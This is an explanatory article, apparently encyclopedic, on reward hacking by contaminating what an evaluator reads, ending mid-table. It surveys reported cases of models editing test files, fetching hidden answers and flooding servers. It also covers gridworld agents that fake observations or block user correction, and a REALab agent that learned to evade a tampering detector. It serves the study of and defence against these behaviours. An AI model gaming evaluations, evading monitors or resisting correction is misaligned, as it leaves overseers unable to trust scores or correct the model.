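# Reward hacking through indirect contamination of an evaluator's input

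## How an agent can change what its evaluator reads

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or answering a customer, then reads the result and picks its next action. An evaluator turns information about that work into a score or verdict. It may be a short program that counts passed tests, a language model that grades essays, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict what people would approve of) or a person with a checklist. The evaluator input is the data the evaluator reads when it scores, such as files, logs, database fields, transcripts or survey answers.

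People use scores to choose between agents, and developers also use them to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and training makes whatever led to a high reward more likely. If a shortcut gets a higher reward than the intended work, training strengthens the shortcut. *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, a background page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "reward hacking" for models that converge on unintended solutions because they earn a high reward. People now also use the term for tests in which the agent isn't being trained and the score is only information for a reader. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, cites a suggestive comparison on a benchmark of tool-using tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a variant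 of it that DeepSeek tuned with reinforcement learning, did so at 13.9%. The comparison covers one model family under one protocol, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere.

Newer models also cheat in evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters while keeping to set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time without being prompted to. The institute does not use "cheating" to imply an intention to deceive. Many of the attempts it lists, such as searching the internet for a solution, involve reading something off limits without changing any record. The finding shows that agents look for shortcuts, but it gives no rate for any single kind. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling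 different kinds of shortcut because fooling a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests and manipulating the environment in which code runs are different mechanisms.

### Three routes to a higher score

Suppose a support agent has 100 tickets and solves 60 of them. Each ticket has a status field that the agent can set to "resolved". The evaluator is a small program that divides the number of tickets marked "resolved" by the total number of tickets. If the agent marks exactly the tickets it has solved, the evaluator gives the correct score of 60%.

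The agent could raise that figure to 100% by solving the other 40 tickets and marking them "resolved". It could also rewrite the counting program to print 100% whatever the database holds. This is direct tampering, which means changing the evaluator itself (its code, parameters, prompt or thresholds) or overwriting its verdict. Or the agent could leave the program alone and mark the other 40 tickets "resolved" without solving them. This is indirect contamination, which means changing what the evaluator reads, so that the score no longer tracks the work even though the evaluator is unchanged.

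| What the agent does | Tickets solved | Tickets marked "resolved" | Counting program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only what it has solved | 60 | 60 | unchanged | 60% |
| Solves and marks the rest (better work) | 100 | 100 | unchanged | 100% |
| Rewrites the program (direct tampering) | 60 | 60 | changed | 100% |
| Marks every ticket (indirect contamination) | 60 | 100 | unchanged | 100% |

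A little notation makes the difference exact. Let *w* be the work, *r* the process that turns work into a record, and *E* the evaluator. Then

score = *E*(*r*(*w*)).

Better work changes *w*, direct tampering changes *E*, and indirect contamination changes *r*. Somebody who sees only the 100% cannot tell which one changed. Inspecting the evaluator can reveal the rewritten program, because the operator can compare it with a saved copy. It cannot reveal the mass marking, because the program is still the one the operator installed and it counts correctly. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), who present *BenchShield*, a system for checking the integrity of agent tests, note that even a correct benchmark scoring function can give a misleading result if the agent influenced its inputs outside the intended path. They also found that exploits typically appear partway through a run, after legitimate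 work, so an agent could plausibly solve 60 tickets honestly and then falsify the rest.

The line between an evaluator and its input is sometimes a matter of judgement. Suppose the counting program loads a settings file that lists which statuses count as solved, and the agent adds "open" to the list. This is direct tampering, even though the agent changed only data and no code, because the list is part of the program's scoring rule. Falsifying a ticket's status is indirect contamination, because the status is a fact the rule is applied to.

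The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, searched its own logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software and tests check whether the fixes work. It found that five models had edited the test files, OpenAI's o4-mini most often, with eight instances. None of these edits succeeded, because the scoring system restores the original test files before grading. This is possible because the tests existed before the agent started, but a record of the agent's own work has no earlier clean copy to restore.

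### Why the evaluator cannot ignore what the agent touches

Forbidding the evaluator to read anything the agent has affected would make the score useless, because it would be the same whatever the agent did. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evaluator of a coding agent reads files the agent produced, runs tests against its code, or checks effects the agent caused, depending on the task. An agent that solves a support ticket also changes something in the world (a refund has arrived, a password works again), and the evaluator has to detect that change through some record of it.

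So influencing the input is not wrong in itself. The honest agent wrote to the evaluator's input 60 times and got the right score. The dishonest agent changes the relationship between the work and the record. "Resolved" used to go with solved tickets, and now it goes with all of them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) base their definition of input tampering on this relationship in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and formalize it in a small gridworld. They note that a reward function relies on an assumed relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter to the task. Some variation in that relationship is harmless. For example, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, the view changes whenever the agent turns its head. An agent tampers with the input when it changes the relationship beyond the range the designer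 intended.

One hypothetical example is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination without going there, and so stops driving. Driving there would also have changed the GPS reading to the same final value, but that reading would have been correct because the passenger would have arrived.

The range in question is the one the designer intended, regardless of what the agent intended. Suppose the support agent sends a fix to all 100 customers, assumes every fix worked, and marks every ticket, but 40 of the fixes failed. The score is 100% with 60 tickets solved, exactly as before. The agent has deceived nobody, but the manager who reads the score is just as badly informed. For evaluations in general, NIST likewise judges the validity of a measurement by whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, and leaves aside whether the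 model understood that it was doing so. A model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions is also a serious problem, but a separate one. The relation between the score and the tickets solved can also break to the agent's disadvantage. If the agent solves 60 tickets but forgets to mark 20 of them, it scores 40%. This isn't reward hacking, but the remedy is likely to be the same.

Many evaluators rely on records that the agent can alter. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits ten popular agent benchmarks and lists trust in output that the agent can influence as one of eight recurring design flaws. Houlamy and colleagues find that in several test frameworks the scoring code is trustworthy but takes its measurements "in state the agent controls". The status field in the example is the simplest kind of agent-writable state, which is data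 the agent can create, change or delete, either directly or through a tool that acts on its request. On a real support desk, the agent's influence may pass through several records before it reaches the score.

Designers have two general defences. They can restrict the evaluator to system-owned state, which is data recorded by a process the agent can neither write to nor instruct. An example is a login service's own log of whether a locked-out customer got back in. The operator can also keep the evaluator's code, prompt, model version, settings, thresholds and reference data fixed until a new numbered version is released, and compare scores only within one version.

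### Leakage and badly chosen measures

An agent can also earn an undeserved score even when the evaluator works properly and the record of the agent's work is accurate. One way is leakage, in which information passes from the evaluation to the agent, such as answers, hidden tests or scoring details that it should not see. If a reviewer plans to check 20 of the 100 tickets and the agent finds the list, it can solve those 20 carefully and neglect the rest. The reviewer will then read 20 accurate records and get a false impression of the other 80.

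Zheng and colleagues report two runs on a benchmark task in which the agent must work out which telecom records belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent built a matching procedure from the records it had. In the other, it found the hidden answers in a public repository, downloaded them and converted them into the required format. Both runs received the full reward. The second submission was a correct file submitted through the permitted route, and comparing it with the right answers could not reveal where it came from. Protecting the record the evaluator reads from alteration would not have helped, because the agent did not need to alter it.

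The other way is to game a badly chosen measure, so that the record is accurate but covers the wrong thing. If the support desk scores replies sent within an hour, the agent can score well by sending 100 prompt but useless replies. CAISI found a case of this kind in its internal version of CVE-Bench, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability and prove it by causing a set effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. Some models flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. The grader's record that the server was down was accurate, but the models had not exploited the vulnerability. Everitt and colleagues describe the general case, in which a reward function gives an unintended high reward to certain states and an agent can go to those states without changing how its observations relate to the world.

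A rough way to tell gaming from indirect contamination is to correct the record and score again. With truthful statuses, the ticket counter returns the correct 60%, so the error was in the record. On the CVE-Bench task there is nothing to correct, and the score stays wrong. The check only works if people agree on what the record should say. If the desk had defined "resolved" as "the agent has replied", marking all 100 answered tickets as resolved would be accurate, and the problem would be the desk's poor choice of measure. Whether the agent's action counts as contamination or gaming therefore depends on a definition that the operator may never have written down.

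### The names in use

"Indirect contamination" is not a standard term, and "contamination" has other, related meanings. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's summary of its log search, Hamin and Edelman sort cheating into two categories. The first, solution contamination, occurs when a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution. It is a form of leakage, so it concerns what the agent reads, whereas indirect contamination concerns what the evaluator reads. CAISI also distinguishes it from training-data contamination, in which the model's training material already included the benchmark. The second category, grader gaming, occurs when a model exploits a gap or misspecification in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the task in the intended spirit. This category is broad enough to include the flooded server and, on a natural reading, the 100 marked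 tickets.

In CAISI's counts, the mix of solution contamination and grader gaming varies by benchmark. CAISI found successful solution contamination in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. It found grader gaming in 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and in 4.8% on its internal CVE-Bench. All four figures are lower bounds, drawn from logs that CAISI had collected for other purposes.

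Measurement tampering is the closest of the "tampering" terms to indirect contamination. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines it as a system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of good results instead of achieving the desired outcome. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes measurement tampering, where the system interferes with sensors or data collection, from reward tampering, where it modifies the reward function or the process that calculates rewards. This distinction is close to the one between indirect contamination and direct tampering, although "manipulating" and "interfering" are poor descriptions of an agent that wrongly believes it has fixed 40 accounts.

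Other papers classify these cases differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts reward tampering with reward gaming, the exploitation of a misspecified reward function. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "tampering" for changes to either evaluation-relevant code or evaluation-relevant state, so the rewritten counter and the falsified tickets would both count. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" as the general term for reward function tampering and RF-input tampering ("RF" stands for reward function). RF-input tampering is the closest formal counterpart of indirect contamination.

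## The rocks and diamonds gridworld: changing the evaluator or changing its input

A gridworld is a board of square cells on which a simulated agent moves one cell at a time. Researchers like gridworlds because they can often work out the best strategy exactly. In the one that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and part of the board is a goal area. At every step, the agent's reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. The best strategy is to push the diamonds in and keep the rocks out, which is also what the designer wants.

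In this basic game the agent can't cheat, because the reward function is a fixed formula that uses the true position of every object. Everitt and colleagues then introduce two variants. In the first, the agent can alter the formula, as the support agent could rewrite the counting program. In the second, it can alter the picture of the board that the formula uses to count diamonds, as the support agent could mark unsolved tickets "resolved". An ordinary reward-maximizing agent cheats in both, but a defence that works in the first can fail completely in the second.

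### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows which variables in a decision problem can affect which others. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamond shapes for its rewards, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides. In the basic game's main chain of arrows, the action affects the state of the board, and the state determines the reward.

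Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to look for instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event only if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Influencing a variable can therefore be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point the same way) from an action to a reward.

Some variables at the support desk pass only half of this test. A public holiday may change how many customers write in, but the agent can't move the holiday. The agent can write anything in its private notes, but they don't affect the score if nobody reads them and the counting program ignores them. The status field passes both halves because the agent sets it and the program counts it.

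Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that the rule is exact for problems with a single decision. They define an incentive by imagining that a different decision affects only the variable in question, while everything else goes on as it would under the agent's best policy. The agent has an incentive to control the variable if this changes the expected reward for every best policy. The expected reward changes for at least one set of numbers if there is a directed path, and for none if there isn't.

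"At least one" is much weaker than "all", because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, and the actual dependence may be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a diagram can establish only the absence of instrumental goals, "and never their presence". For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it, even though the diagram contains the path and the agent may be able to do so.

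Showing that an incentive exists requires additional facts about what the agent stands to gain. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on humans overriding AI systems, adds the premise that if human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has an instrumental incentive to modify that enforcement. The diagrams also can't rank incentives by strength, and their accuracy depends on the causal knowledge of the person who draws them. If that person forgets an arrow, the diagram can wrongly rule out an incentive.

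*Agent Incentives* gives an example of how a designer can use the rule. A recommender system earns reward for clicks, and the posts it shows can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The system may therefore gain by making people's opinions easier to exploit. The designer could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. Posts would still affect opinions, but opinions would no longer affect the reward, so the incentive to change them would disappear. The prediction has to be about the original user, because a model that reflects the effects of earlier posts would bring the problem back.

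### Flipping the value of a rock

In the first variant the reward at each step is

R = R(S; Θᴿ),

where S is the state of the board and Θᴿ (theta) is a parameter that says which reward function is in force. In an ordinary game Θᴿ never changes. Here it is part of the world, and the agent's actions can affect it.

The board has one tile for the value of a diamond and another for the value of a rock. Each value is +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on its tile. The reward is the value of a diamond times the number of diamonds in the goal area, plus the value of a rock times the number of rocks there. A third tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game starts with these values reversed, so rocks increase the reward and diamonds reduce it. The designer expects the agent to visit the user's tile, which would correct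 the values, and to avoid the value tiles.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks. The reward per step then depends on which values are in force and on what the agent has pushed into the goal area:

| Values in force | Only the diamond | Only the two rocks | All three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (diamond −1, rock +1) | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Intended (diamond +1, rock −1) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
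| After tampering (both +1) | +1 | +2 | +3 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will receive, sets both values to +1 and then collects everything. In this example it receives 3 per step for a result that is worth −1 by the user's standard. The diagram has two paths from action to reward. One goes through the state of the board, which is the path the designer wants the agent to use, and the other goes through Θᴿ.

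Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering as influencing the reward function by breaking one of the conditions under which the designer expected it to be right, or to become right. An agent can break such a condition by stepping on a value tile or by walking around the user. Walking around the user leaves the values unchanged, but it is still tampering because they would otherwise have been corrected. Similarly, an agent on the support desk would be tampering if it blocked a scheduled repair of the counting program, even though an operator who compared the program with a saved copy would find no difference.

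*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment with a related board. Words on the board describe which objects earn reward, and the agent can push the words around, a mechanic borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The description is correct at first and assigns reward to diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to change the description and collect rocks. It earned more reward than an agent built to resist tampering but was much worse at collecting diamonds, so choosing between the two on reward alone would have favored the wrong agent.

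### Planning with the current reward function

The agent that resisted tampering used current-reward-function (current-RF) optimization, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts where each possible plan would lead and scores the results with its current reward function. At time k, a standard agent adds up the rewards R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ) over future steps t, using the reward parameters that will apply at each step, while a current-RF agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θᴿₖ), using the present parameters throughout.

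Current-RF optimization removes the direct gain from flipping a value. If diamonds count −1 now, the agent counts them at −1 when it plans, even for a future where it has changed the tile to +1. The agent might do better if the present values were different, but it can't change them, because they were in place before it acted. It can still step on the tile, but the designer has removed the arrow from the later reward function to the reward the agent plans for. *The Veto Variable* still presents current-RF optimization as one condition that removes the incentive to tamper with a reward process.

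However, the agent's later actions will follow whatever values are in force then, so it can still change its future behaviour by changing the values. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs according to whether the agent takes this into account when it plans.

An agent that does take it into account has a reason to protect its present reward function, so that its later actions keep serving the same goal. In the gridworld, the initial values favour rocks, so the agent avoids both the user and the value tiles and gathers rocks for the rest of the game. The agent has prevented the user from correcting the reward function, though it hasn't altered the function itself, and the user gets no diamonds.

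The other design plans as though it would keep following its current values even if they were changed. It has no reason to seek out the value tiles or avoid the user, so it walks past the user, receives the correct values and gathers diamonds as intended. Its behaviour can look odd, because it may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then push them out again after a correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to leave the user free to change it.

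The guarantee for the first design, that it has no reason to influence the reward function except to preserve it, needs three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, which means it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it because the user's reaction would be informative.
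- The reward depends on the state of the world, and not on which reward function is in force at the time. Otherwise a reward function could pay the agent for having a particular reward function.

The second design needs only the first and third assumptions, and it has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function. Everitt and colleagues concede that the assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts. They also describe uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it should expect to end up with.

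The experiment with the pushable words used a simple form of the method. The researchers trained one estimate of how many rocks a course of action would bring in and another of how many diamonds, and the current description on the board determined which estimate the agent maximized. This works when the reward function has two possible settings. They thought most algorithms that plan with a model of the world would be relatively easy to convert to the method, and that those that don't might be harder.

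### Fake diamonds on the camera

In the second variant the reward function no longer has direct access to the board. It reads an observation,

O = O(S; Θᴼ),

where Θᴼ describes how the observation relates to the features of the board that matter for the task. Putting the two equations together gives

R = R(O(S; Θᴼ); Θᴿ),

which has the same form as the support desk's score = *E*(*r*(*w*)). The state S corresponds to the work, O to the process that turns work into a record, and R to the evaluator.

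The agent's camera covers four tiles, above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest picture of the goal area. Visiting one of two special tiles adds a fake diamond to one of the four positions in the camera's view, and visiting the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to small pictures taped over part of the lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

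There is one real diamond on this board. An honest agent can take one step up and then walk right, pushing the diamond into the goal area. A standard agent gets more reward by visiting the fake-diamond tile until all four positions are full and then going to the goal area. If its whole view lies inside the goal area, the reward function counts four diamonds where there is at most one. The designer's formula is unchanged, and it correctly counts the diamonds in the observation. The path now runs from the action to Θᴼ, then to the observation, then to the reward.

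In this notation, the agent tampers with the input when it pushes Θᴼ outside its intended range. Everitt and colleagues define that range in terms of the features that matter for the task. This matters when an agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of a working camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the full state of the world and the image is unchanged, and a test of whether the camera works would find no fault. However, diamonds in the image no longer correspond to diamonds in the goal area.

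A changed input relation is therefore harder to check than a changed program. A reward function takes a string of bits, so an inspector can run it on any input. To test the counting program, they can give it a made-up database with 60 resolved tickets out of 100 and see whether it prints 60%. The function that produces the observation takes a state of the world as its input, which the inspector can't simply type in. To find out whether "resolved" still means solved, they have to find tickets whose true outcome they know from another source. Old tickets may not be enough, because the agent may have changed how it marks tickets since then.

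If the agent sees through the same camera as the reward function, covering the lens also deprives it of information it may need for its next move, which can discourage it from tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that this restraint disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate observations, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger. Observations are usually separate on a support desk, where the agent can falsify a status field and still read the customer's messages.

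### The delusion box

The idea of an agent that falsifies its own input is older than the gridworld. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) described an imaginary device called a delusion box, which everything the outside world sends to the agent must pass through. At each step the agent supplies a small program along with its ordinary action, and the box uses that program to transform the incoming observation. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

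For an agent that maximizes reward, the reward is part of the observation, so it can tell the box to report the maximum, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau work out how sure the agent must be that the box exists before this pays. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward the agent expects from honest work if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent could earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

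P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 67% if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% if it earns 0.9. A higher average delays the switch, but as long as r̄ is below 1, an agent that becomes certain enough will switch.

Ring and Orseau argue that agents with other goals would also use the box. An agent that wants to observe a certain result can have the box produce that observation, and an agent that earns utility for correct predictions can have it produce something easy to predict. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which gains most from observations it didn't expect and so has a reason to keep looking at the real world. Most of these arguments are not full proofs, and they concern idealized agents that no computer could run.

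Their paper also notes in passing that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box. The gridworld shows why. A current-RF agent scores possible futures with its present reward function. If that function counts diamonds in an image, a future in which the image is full of fake diamonds scores well, so protecting the function from changes does not protect its input.

### Rewards from histories and from beliefs

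Everitt and colleagues describe two remedies for input tampering. One is a history-based reward function, which uses everything the agent has observed and done so far instead of only the latest observation. In the camera gridworld, such a function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks right and then stops. An agent that detours to the fake-diamond tile gets no reward, however many diamonds appear in its view.

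A reward function of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy without random choices reliably does the task. But a designer who can write down the right sequence of actions could program the agent to carry it out. In practice, people want a reward function that rewards success however the agent achieves it, which is difficult when the agent can influence the evidence. History-based rewards also can't solve reward function tampering by themselves, because the original function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it. Designers can combine them with current-RF optimization.

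Hibbard (2011) proposes the second remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent learns a model of its environment from all its past actions and observations. It then calculates its utility (his equivalent of reward) from the state of the world according to that model, using a utility function the designer specified in advance. In his example, a guessing game, three hidden on-off variables follow a regular pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of coming out wrong at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and earns utility for matching the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box.

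Faking the observations doesn't help this agent, because its utility depends on its estimate of the third variable. If it can do no better than 50–50, its expected utility is 0.5 whatever it guesses. To do better, it has to keep track of the pattern, which requires noticing the occasional errors. Hibbard proves that in this example the agent won't use the box.

He acknowledges that he works through examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents, and that the designer has to describe what matters well enough for the agent to find it in a model it hasn't learned yet. The argument also depends on the 1% of errors. If the world were perfectly regular, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need its eyes and would lose nothing by blinding itself.

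Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what has probably happened, so observations affect the reward only by changing that summary. An agent with accurate beliefs would represent the camera scene as one diamond on the board and four fakes on the lens, and the reward function could then count one diamond.

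For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose one predictive model encodes "90% sure that the state is 1, not 2" as (0.9, 0.1), and another encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models, the reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour even though nothing in the world had changed. As with the two designs of current-RF agent, an agent that plans around changes to its predictive model may try to preserve the model. An agent that ignores those changes has no goal of influencing the model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

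The beliefs must also include the relevant fact. An agent trained to predict what it will see next has a reason to keep track of real diamonds only if they will sometimes affect what it sees. In the gridworld they will, because the agent starts with a clear view and can always get it back by trying to add a fifth fake. On a support desk, an agent that never hears from a customer again may have no basis for an accurate belief about whether the fix worked. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when the task is clearly done, so that the agent has a reason to produce the evidence.

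### Which arrows the two defences remove

The operator of a support desk can restrict the evaluator to system-owned state and freeze it for each release. Everitt and colleagues analyse neither defence, so applying their diagrams to these defences extends the paper.

Freezing the evaluator is meant to remove the arrow from the agent's action to Θᴿ. This works only if the agent has no means of changing the counting program, its settings or its verdict; the operator's decision not to edit the program isn't enough. Even then, the path through Θᴼ remains, so a frozen counting program will still report 100% for a desk full of falsified tickets.

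Restricting the evaluator to system-owned state removes the arrow from the action to Θᴼ. The restriction must also preserve the path from the action through S to the observation, which carries the agent's real work. A login service's own log can meet both requirements. If the agent fixes a locked account, the customer logs in and the service records the login. But if the agent has a tool for logging in as the customer, it can create the same entry without helping anyone, which restores the arrow from the action to Θᴼ.

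| Measure | Arrow it removes | Path that remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator, closed to the agent | action → Θᴿ | action → Θᴼ → observation → reward |
| System-owned state | action → Θᴼ | action → Θᴿ → reward |
| Current-RF optimization | later Θᴿ → the reward the agent plans for | action → Θᴼ → observation → reward |
| Belief-based rewards | observation → reward | action → Θᴼ → observation → belief → reward |

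Under belief-based rewards, in the last row, a path still leads from the agent's action through the observation to the reward, so the diagram alone doesn't rule out tampering. Protection depends on the quality of the agent's beliefs, because fake diamonds stop earning reward when the agent's own model represents them as fakes and the reward function distinguishes them from real ones.

With both of the operator's defences in place, the agent can affect its reward only through the state of the world. It can still do so in bad ways, such as sending useless replies to meet a speed target.

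Both defences are forms of isolation. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences, but they don't test this forecast. They would rather design the agent so that it gains nothing by tampering. In 2021 they also judged that current reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. CAISI has since searched logs and found language models editing test files, though without success.

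Their alternative, current-RF optimization, also depends on missing arrows, because it requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. Somebody has to make sure that this is true. It also requires control over what the agent maximizes. A company that runs its support desk on another firm's language model usually doesn't have that control, and the model may never have trained on the desk's score. The company can then use the diagram to see which shortcuts would raise the score, but not to predict whether the model will take them. It has to rely mainly on isolation, and it should check which arrows are missing each time the agent gets a new tool or a more capable model.

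## Simulated worlds where the agent can disturb its own feedback

In the rocks and diamonds gridworld, the agent can tamper only because the designers added special tiles to allow it. In November 2020, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind presented *REALab*, a platform for 3D simulations in which tampering needs no special rule. The agent's feedback passes through ordinary objects on the floor, and the agent can change the feedback by pushing, carrying or throwing them. The researchers intended the platform as a "unit test" for learning methods. If a method leads to tampering in REALab, developers should be very wary of using it in the real world. A method that passes may still fail in the real world, which offers many more ways to tamper.

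### Feedback stored in blocks

Most simulators send rewards to the learning algorithm through a channel outside the simulated world, so the agent cannot alter them on the way. REALab has no such channel. It stores each number in a register, usually as the distance along one axis between two blocks. To write a number, the platform places the "offset" block at that distance from the "base" block's original position. To read the number, it measures the current distance between the two blocks.

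The agent can exploit this in two ways. If it pushes the offset block 5 units outward, a reward of 1 reads as 6, but the next write puts the block back. If it pushes the base block 5 units the other way, this reward and every later one read 5 too high, because each write still positions the offset block relative to the base block's old position.

The evaluator in REALab is a program called the feedback provider, which can read and write registers. One register may hold the agent's score so far. An agent that moves this register contaminates the evaluator's input, much like RF-input tampering in the gridworld. Moving the register that holds the reward is direct tampering, because it overwrites the evaluator's output.

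Formally, the agent is in a state S and submits a query K, for example a question about how good some action would be. The provider answers with feedback D = δ(S, K), but the agent receives

D̃ = c(S′, K, D),

where S′ is the next state and c is the corruption function. In REALab nobody has to write c down, because it follows from the physics of the blocks.

Kumar and colleagues measure tampering as the gap between the number written to a register and the number read from it. They concede that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that knocks a block aside as it passes. They therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline and checking its true return, the total reward it earns by the task's real scoring rule. The true return also matters because the gap can miss tampering. If the agent moves the score register, the provider writes a wrong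 reward and the agent reads that same value, so the gap at the reward register is zero.

### Apples or blocks

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used the platform to compare learning methods. In its main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each in a large room. If it stands on a sensor, a door opens to a room with a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first. The paper counted an episode as tampering if the gap between written and observed feedback ever exceeded 10.

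A standard reinforcement learning agent went to the blocks and ignored the apples. It tampered in 78% of episodes and earned a mean true return of 1.0. An otherwise similar agent that received its rewards through a secure channel earned 14.8. The secure agent had nothing to gain by moving blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, which is a reasonable baseline for accidents.

Penalizing detected tampering can fail when an agent is trained against the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled examples of tampering and honest play. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward when the network suspected tampering, and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not seen in training. But a new agent trained against the detector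 learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, whereas the standard agent had moved one block to its target position. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped the detector in 46%.

Another approach is to train the agent on approval feedback, where a supervisor scores each action by how good it is overall, including its later consequences. The agent then only needs to pick the action with the highest approval at each step, and the algorithm ignores all later feedback. Researchers call this myopic learning. A myopic agent has no reason to walk across the room to reach a register, because the walk earns no approval. In the experiment, the agent collected apples until its route took it past a register, threw the block to get high feedback, and went back to the apples. Tampering fell to 26% with one learning algorithm and 18% with another.

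### Asking about one action and taking another

The myopic agent still tampers when a block is within reach, because the feedback on each action arrives after the action has taken effect. Having the supervisor score each action before the agent carries it out would avoid the problem, but the agent would have to wait for an answer at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy (its probabilities of choosing each action). It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the feedback on the one it asked about.

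Suppose the agent can work or tamper. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 5 to the feedback the agent receives. An ordinary approval agent requests feedback on the action it has just taken. It receives 1 after working and 0 + 5 = 5 after tampering, so it learns to tamper.

Now let the agent draw the two actions independently, and let p be its current probability of tampering. Whatever it asks about, there is a probability p that it has just tampered, which adds 5p to the feedback on average. The expected feedback is

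- 1 + 5p for a question about work, and
- 0 + 5p for a question about tampering.

For every value of p, the agent still expects 1 more for work than for tampering. At p = 0.2, for example, it expects 2 for work and 1 for tampering. Its feedback is still inflated, but the inflation no longer gives an advantage to the action that caused it.

The same cancellation appears in the learning rule. A policy gradient algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the action asked about in proportion to the feedback. In the two-action case, let a single number θ control the probability of tampering, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A question about tampering changes θ by the feedback times (1 − p), and a question about work changes it by the feedback times −p, apart from a constant step size. The expected change is

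- for ordinary approval: p·5·(1 − p) − (1 − p)·1·p = +4p(1 − p);
- for decoupled approval: p·5p·(1 − p) − (1 − p)(1 + 5p)·p = −p(1 − p).

Ordinary learning therefore pushes the agent towards tampering, while decoupled learning pushes it away exactly as hard as it would if tampering were impossible. Uesato and colleagues prove this for any number of actions. The corruption contributes to the average update its own average multiplied by the average of ∇log π(K), the direction in which each question moves the policy. The second average is always zero because the probabilities must sum to 1. The two averages can be separated only because the agent draws its two actions independently.

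The results on Unlock Door fit the theory:

| Learning method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
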